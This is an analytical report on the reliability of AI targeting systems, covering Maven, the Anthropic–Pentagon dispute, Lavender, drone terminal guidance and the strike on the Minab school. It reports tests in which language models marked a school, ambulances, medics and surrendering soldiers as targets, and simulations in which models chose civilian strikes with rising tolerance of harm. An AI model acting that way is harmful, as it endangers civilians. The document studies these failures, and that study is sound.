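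The average also doesn't show when errors occur. An average of twenty a day could mean about twenty every day, or none for nine days and 200 on the tenth, when the system encounters a type of building absent from its training data. After nine days without an error, reviewers would be poorly prepared to notice the 200.

The share of nominations that are wrong may also rise as a campaign goes on, even if neither the system nor the opponent changes. Suppose 3,000 of 30,000 objects in a region are real targets, and a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. It nominates 2,700 real targets and 54 other objects, so about 2% of its nominations are wrong. Once the army has destroyed those 2,700 targets, only 300 remain among 27,000 other objects. If the system examines new images with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, it nominates 270 real targets and 54 other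 objects, so one nomination in six is wrong. A fast system reaches this stage sooner, and a staff with a daily quota has a reason to keep nominating targets after reaching it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument from unreliability became a public dispute in 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used it against the Pentagon, its customer. In late 2025, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

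Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, and that the department hadn't accepted. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also said new contract language from the department had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

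The Pentagon's answer was mostly about who decides. At a meeting two days before the statement, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would hold "any veto power" over it. An Anthropic executive who was there gave this account, which is undisputed. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

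These positions conflict less than they seem. Amodei agrees that the department makes military decisions, and Hegseth didn't claim that Claude was reliable enough to fire a weapon. A use can be lawful even if the system isn't fit for it. The Pentagon could reply that its own directive requires tests before any autonomous weapon enters service, so a supplier's restriction adds nothing. That is reasonable as long as the directive stays in force and officials don't waive the reviews. The restriction was also weaker in practice than the word "veto" suggests. The district court found it purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see how the department used the model.

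Anthropic's position has gaps too. Amodei's statement gives no error rate, no test results and no standard that a future system would have to meet. It covers fully autonomous weapons in general, although firing a gun at sea and searching for fighters in a town require very different capabilities. It also doesn't cover decision support, where a model that isn't reliable enough to fire can still affect who dies by ranking the targets that people approve. CBS News found that Maven's interface still relied on Claude during the Moroccan exercise.

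After Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The company sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. If so, replacing Claude with a model from a more willing supplier removes the contractual restriction but gives no reason to expect fewer errors.

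The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. The court also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

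Both sides in this case used the model's unpredictability as an argument. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The judges worried that Claude might refuse or fail a military task, while Amodei worried that it might carry one out wrongly. Both concerns arise because it is hard to predict what a learned model will do in a situation that nobody has tested, and neither side published measurements of how large the problem is.

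The dispute was still open in late November. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has a record of reversing panels that favoured the executive.

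On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he gave battlefield management and weapons development as examples of what the company forbids, and said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". His examples go well beyond the two restrictions the district court described. Amodei's February statement also lists operational planning among the military uses Anthropic supported. Either Anthropic's terms have changed since then, or Michael described them loosely.

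### The Red Cross and the Geneva conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In its 2021 position, the ICRC described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the weapons that would be restricted, it recommended limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and on use where civilians are present.

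Under these rules the gun at sea would probably remain lawful, and so would the anti-tank drone if its users kept it to a small area away from civilians. An autonomous weapon that searched a town for fighters would be illegal however accurate it was, because it targets people. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because any learned detector is predictable in some conditions and not in others. States would have to agree on how much evidence of predictability to require, and for which conditions.

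States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general asked them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that a large majority wants.

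Their review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with a compromise, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. A group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding treaty is "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one and said that "the imperative to act remains".

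## What published tests and the record of use show about targeting systems

Without some idea of how existing systems perform, states can't agree on how predictable a weapon must be, and commanders can't set a tolerable error rate. The few published figures measure different things: how well software recognises objects, whether a language model will mark a target at all, and whether a drone hits the target its pilot chose.

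### Maven's early accuracy figures

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data on the accuracy of Maven. Air Force Times reports that, in these data, Maven made correct identifications roughly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Maven's 60% is an average, so it depends on how many of the images showed bad weather. If a quarter of them did and Maven was correct on 30% of those, it must have been correct on 70% of the rest. If all the images came from clear days, 60% was its accuracy in good conditions. The analysts' 84% also depends on the mix of weather. People find it hard to identify vehicles in fog too, so these figures don't show whether the gap between Maven and the analysts was wider or narrower in bad weather.

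"Correctly identify" seems to refer to sensitivity, which doesn't account for false alarms. A program that finds only 60% of targets can still be useful because it is fast. Suppose 10,000 images contain 1,000 launchers, and analysts have time to look at 500 of the images. They will see about 50 launchers and identify 42, while a program that examines every image will identify 600. The usefulness of those 600 reports depends on how many tractors and lorries the program also reports as launchers, which the three percentages don't measure.

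These figures come from an earlier version of Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Claude was added to the system in late 2024. Palantir has changed it again since. The version that American forces used against Iran may have been better or worse at recognising objects.

### Thirty-two trials on one school

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* on 17 November 2026. In one of the report's experiments, researchers gave language models real satellite images of Minab, where an elementary school stands beside a military complex, and asked them to mark military targets. American missiles hit the school on 28 February.

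Each model was given the request 32 times. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times (69%) and OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude's rate was double that of any other company's model.

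A standard 95% confidence interval for 22 out of 32 is about 51% to 82%. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The difference between Claude and the OpenAI models is therefore far too large to be due to chance.

Both ranges apply only to this request about this school. The 32 runs give a rough estimate of how often a model marks the school, but they don't show how it would treat a different one. Claude's 22 out of 32 could mean that it marks every school next to a base about 69% of the time, or that something peculiar to this building misled it and it would mark almost no others. For a claim about schools in general, the sample size is one, because every run used the same school.

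Minab is also an unusual site. Vals AI presumably picked it because a real strike had gone wrong there, so it is useful for testing whether a model can make the same mistake, but poor for estimating how often models make such mistakes. The strike made news worldwide, so a model with recent enough training data might recognise the place.

A model can also leave the school unmarked without having recognised it. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. At that rate, the older model could rarely have marked the school, but it must usually have left the real military buildings next door unmarked too. To tell whether a model recognises schools or just marks few targets, evaluators need to count both the schools it marks and the military buildings it misses.

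When the request was worded differently, the three OpenAI models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times out of 32, while Opus 5.5's count hardly changed, at 23. The site was the same, so their zeros under the ordinary request are weak evidence that the OpenAI models can recognise a school from above. Vals AI also concluded that the models' safeguards against this kind of use were generally weak.

In another experiment, the researchers built a computer-generated, fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics, and asked models to find targets in simulated drone pictures. Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and medical staff as targets, and in one scene it marked 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. Press reports also quote the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target (71% for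 Opus 5.5). That share isn't an error rate, because the battlefield also contained lawful targets. Most of the pictures were synthetic, so the results may not carry over to real footage.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the uses in the report were "very clearly" against the company's rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that it was already developing more safeguards. The spokesperson added that the evaluation tested Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models and is also adding safeguards. Google said it doesn't design its models for these purposes. A Pentagon official declined to comment on the report but said the department was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs.

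Anthropic's point about image recognition is fair, and Vals AI largely agrees with it. The researchers tested no weapon, and they write that they didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the laws of war or performance in real American military work. They used commercial models, not the versions available to governments, and left out the legal checks and human reviewers of a real process. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) also notes that there is no evidence that anyone used a tested model in the strike. But anyone using a language model to check old target records against new satellite images would rely on this kind of recognition, and 22 wrong answers out of 32 on a building with a football pitch is a bad sign for that use, even from a single site.

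### Questions about law and simulated wars

Researchers also test language models on the rules of war. They turn passages from the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics codes into multiple-choice questions, then count how often a model answers correctly or declines to answer. These tests can identify models that get the rules wrong, and they are easy to repeat with every new version.

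A written test question supplies facts that a targeting system would have to detect for itself. The question might describe a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, and ask whether anyone may attack him. A model working from a camera image has to detect the raised hands before it can apply the rule. Suppose a model detects the surrender in 60% of pictures of surrendering soldiers, applies the rule correctly in 98% of those cases, and marks the soldier as a target in all the others. It would avoid targeting about 59% of surrendering soldiers, yet it could score 98% on the written test.

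Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of crises in three parts of the world. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for nations, choosing actions over many turns. All three models chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so an army's choice of model could matter a good deal.

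A measure of the civilian casualties implied by the models' choices rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall describes this as escalating tolerance of harm. The rise could partly reflect worsening crises, since a model may choose harsher actions in a worse situation even if its tolerance hasn't changed.

These models are old, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, or that each situation had one right answer. The models also picked from a written catalogue of actions. A model that chose a civilian target presumably had a description of it in words, so the study did not test whether the model would have recognised that target in a picture.

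How to fix these faults depends on their cause. When a model marks a surrendering soldier in a drone picture, it may have missed the raised hands, failed to connect them with the rule, or identified the surrender and marked the soldier anyway. More training images would help only if it had missed the hands. Evaluators could look for the cause by asking the model to describe each picture before asking it for targets, although the description might not reveal what determined its answer.

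### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is, by most accounts, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army authorised wide use of its output after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% to be correct.

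Shoker and Dorsey also cite the list of 37,000, along with reports that some soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or less than a month of eight-hour days.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, a precision of 90%, about 3,700 of the people on it didn't belong there. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, and if Lavender rated nearly all of them, as the officers said, 3,700 mistakes amount to a false-positive rate of under 0.2%. An official could truthfully quote either number, but the 10% matters to an officer holding a name from the list because it is the share of listed people who were wrongly included.

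The main weakness of the check is that staff must have compared the names with intelligence records, perhaps some of the same records that the system used. One of Abraham's sources also said that the people who trained Lavender had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as correctly identified. The sample size is a smaller problem. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%.

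An average accuracy of 90% can also hide much lower accuracy near the cutoff. A system that ranks people is usually right more often about those at the top of its list, so an army that lengthens the list adds names that are less likely to be correct. A sample drawn before the list grew would not show this drop in accuracy.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts have to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that a tool exists that helps analysts compile information on suspected fighters. Claims about how it rated people, how often it was wrong and how carefully anyone checked its output rest on the accounts of anonymous officers, which the army disputes.

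### Drones that find their own way to the target

Many small attack drones in Ukraine now carry software that takes over for the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot locks on to a vehicle on the video screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that patch of the image. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar put the share of drones that hit their targets at 10–20% under manual control and 70–80% with this software. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

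These hit rates measure how well the software follows a target that a person has already chosen. A drone that locks on to an ambulance and strikes it therefore counts as a hit. The rates also depend on whether a unit counts drones that failed on take-off or never found anything to attack.

Software seems to do much worse when it has to recognise targets without a person. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. If software recognised 45% of targets and hit 75% of those, it would hit about a third of all targets unaided.

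Matviyuk's figure is an estimate he gave in an interview, not a trial result. His company sells such drones, which gives him a reason to exaggerate their performance, so the low figure is more believable than a high one would be. But it covers only the targets the software misses, not how often the software picks a civilian car, which is the error Matviyuk says his company keeps a human operator to prevent.

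### The American campaign in Iran

The war with Iran shows how fast a military can strike targets with these systems. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 in the first four days. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

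Maven recommended targets and weapons, and proposed which unit should carry out each attack. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said such tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits these systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. If that rate held for all 38 days, the systems proposed about three times as many targets as American forces struck. People may have rejected two out of three proposals, or there may not have been enough aircraft and missiles to strike them all. These explanations imply very different amounts of human scrutiny.

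The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets. The New York Times and others reported damage to civilian buildings, and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran over the first 40 days. Dividing the deaths by the number of targets wouldn't give an error rate, because Israel was also bombing Iran and its strikes may have caused some of the deaths. Strikes on correctly identified targets also kill civilians, and a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may kill nobody.

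The deaths also came in clusters. The school in Minab alone accounts for about a tenth of Airwars's total.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and posted on social media.

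None of this reached the entry in the main American targeting database. According to several news reports that Völkerrechtsblog summarises, Central Command took its coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Intelligence officers are supposed to check such data against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and investigators have been looking into that agency's role. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 had recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database.

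In late February 2026, staff entered the site into Maven along with many others, and it became a recommended target for the first day, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg. No member of the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed it. Such reviews weren't compulsory, but they had become routine before the department cut the teams by roughly 90%, leaving Central Command with one person out of ten. It isn't clear that a review would have caught the mistake.

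Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Minab school and its grounds on a Saturday morning. About 260 pupils were there, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) found that strikes also hit a health clinic and other buildings nearby, apparently in the same attack on the military complex.

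Nobody has published a final count of the dead. NPR reported some 165 in the first week, many of them schoolgirls. Other accounts give at least 168 or at least 175. The Los Angeles Times puts the number at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Most of the figures trace back to Iranian officials or state media. The low and high counts differ by about 25, but in all the accounts most of the dead were children.

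Several facts no longer seem to be in serious doubt. The building had been a school for years. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, identified an American Tomahawk missile from video and satellite images. The US military's own preliminary review found that American forces were likely responsible, although the government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Unnamed officials are the source for the outdated database entry, but different outlets reported it independently and nobody in the government appears to have disputed it.

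#### What part AI played

The main dispute is over the role of AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error in wartime. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that analysts choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and that it had probably been on a list for years. They add that reviewers would have checked the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. The Asser Institute also thought it unlikely that Claude was the primary cause.

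The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for its September investigation attributed a larger role to AI. They said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to catch stale intelligence and had relied on it too much. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and says that catching stale intelligence isn't its job.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Software didn't create the database entry, so the former officials can be right about where the error began. People may still have checked the entry less carefully because they thought Maven would do it, which would be a form of automation bias. Semafor's sources were also describing how such targets normally reach a list. Bloomberg's sources had been directly involved in the inquiry, so they were better placed to know what happened at Minab, but they spoke anonymously about a report that outsiders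 can't read.

There is less evidence about Claude's role. News outlets agree that it was part of Maven and that the military used it in the campaign, but none of the accounts above shows that it ranked or assessed this target. The evidence therefore doesn't establish either that a language model picked the school or that AI had nothing to do with the strike.

A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that, after the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. The function has reportedly caught some anomalies, which suggests that such a check was technically possible. The person gave no numbers for how many bad entries it misses or how many good ones it wrongly flags.

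#### The inquiries

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but the department still called it ongoing in November. CNN reported in July that an intelligence review had also stalled. According to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of CNN's report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, analysts finished the first two phases of a damage assessment within a week, but nobody authorised the third, on the causes.

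On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission published the most detailed official findings so far. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says that the mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The mission concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

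The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That differs from the account in which planners worked only from an old database entry. Both could be true, since a report of a commander at "the naval compound" would look more credible to someone whose database still listed the school as part of it. Updating the database would fix the old entry, but a false report of a person's whereabouts could still send a missile to a building that the database describes correctly. Publishing the Pentagon's report might show which account is right.

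### What is missing from the public record

Minab is one confirmed mistake among more than 1,000 targets on the first day. The UN mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, where it said 22 civilians were killed or injured, but Central Command has said that American forces launched no strikes into that city that day. Inferring an error rate of 0.1% from the one confirmed mistake would be wrong, because it assumes that every other mistake came to light. A wrongly targeted house with nobody inside, for example, might never be noticed.

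Estimating the rate of mistaken strikes would require following up a random sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaint. Even then, a check of 300 strikes that found no mistakes would be consistent with as many as about 130 mistaken ones among 13,000. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff might do such work, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

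The test figures also have gaps. For Maven, the public has one overall percentage and a much lower one for "adverse conditions", but not the number of images, the places or the types of object. Nobody could work out from these how it performs over an Iranian town in clear weather. The accounts of Lavender give the share of names that were wrong but don't break it down by age, occupation or source of evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the errors fell mostly on rescue workers, relatives of fighters or people with common names. Drone hit rates leave out what the drones hit by mistake.

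None of the figures for Maven or the Ukrainian drones includes the number of false positives. This is the most serious omission, because false positives put civilians at risk. The error rate for Lavender comes from anonymous officers whose account the army disputes.

Armed forces have some good reasons for secrecy. An opponent that learned a detector fails in snow or under a certain kind of netting would know when to move and what to buy. That argument is weaker for errors that harm civilians, because an opponent gains little from learning how often a system mistakes schools for barracks, unless it plans to house troops in schools. The argument doesn't apply to a finished report about a strike whose location and victims are already public knowledge.

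Congress may force the release of the Minab report, at least to its own members. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand it over within 30 days of the investigation's completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language, according to The Straits Times. In November the Pentagon said the investigation was still not complete.
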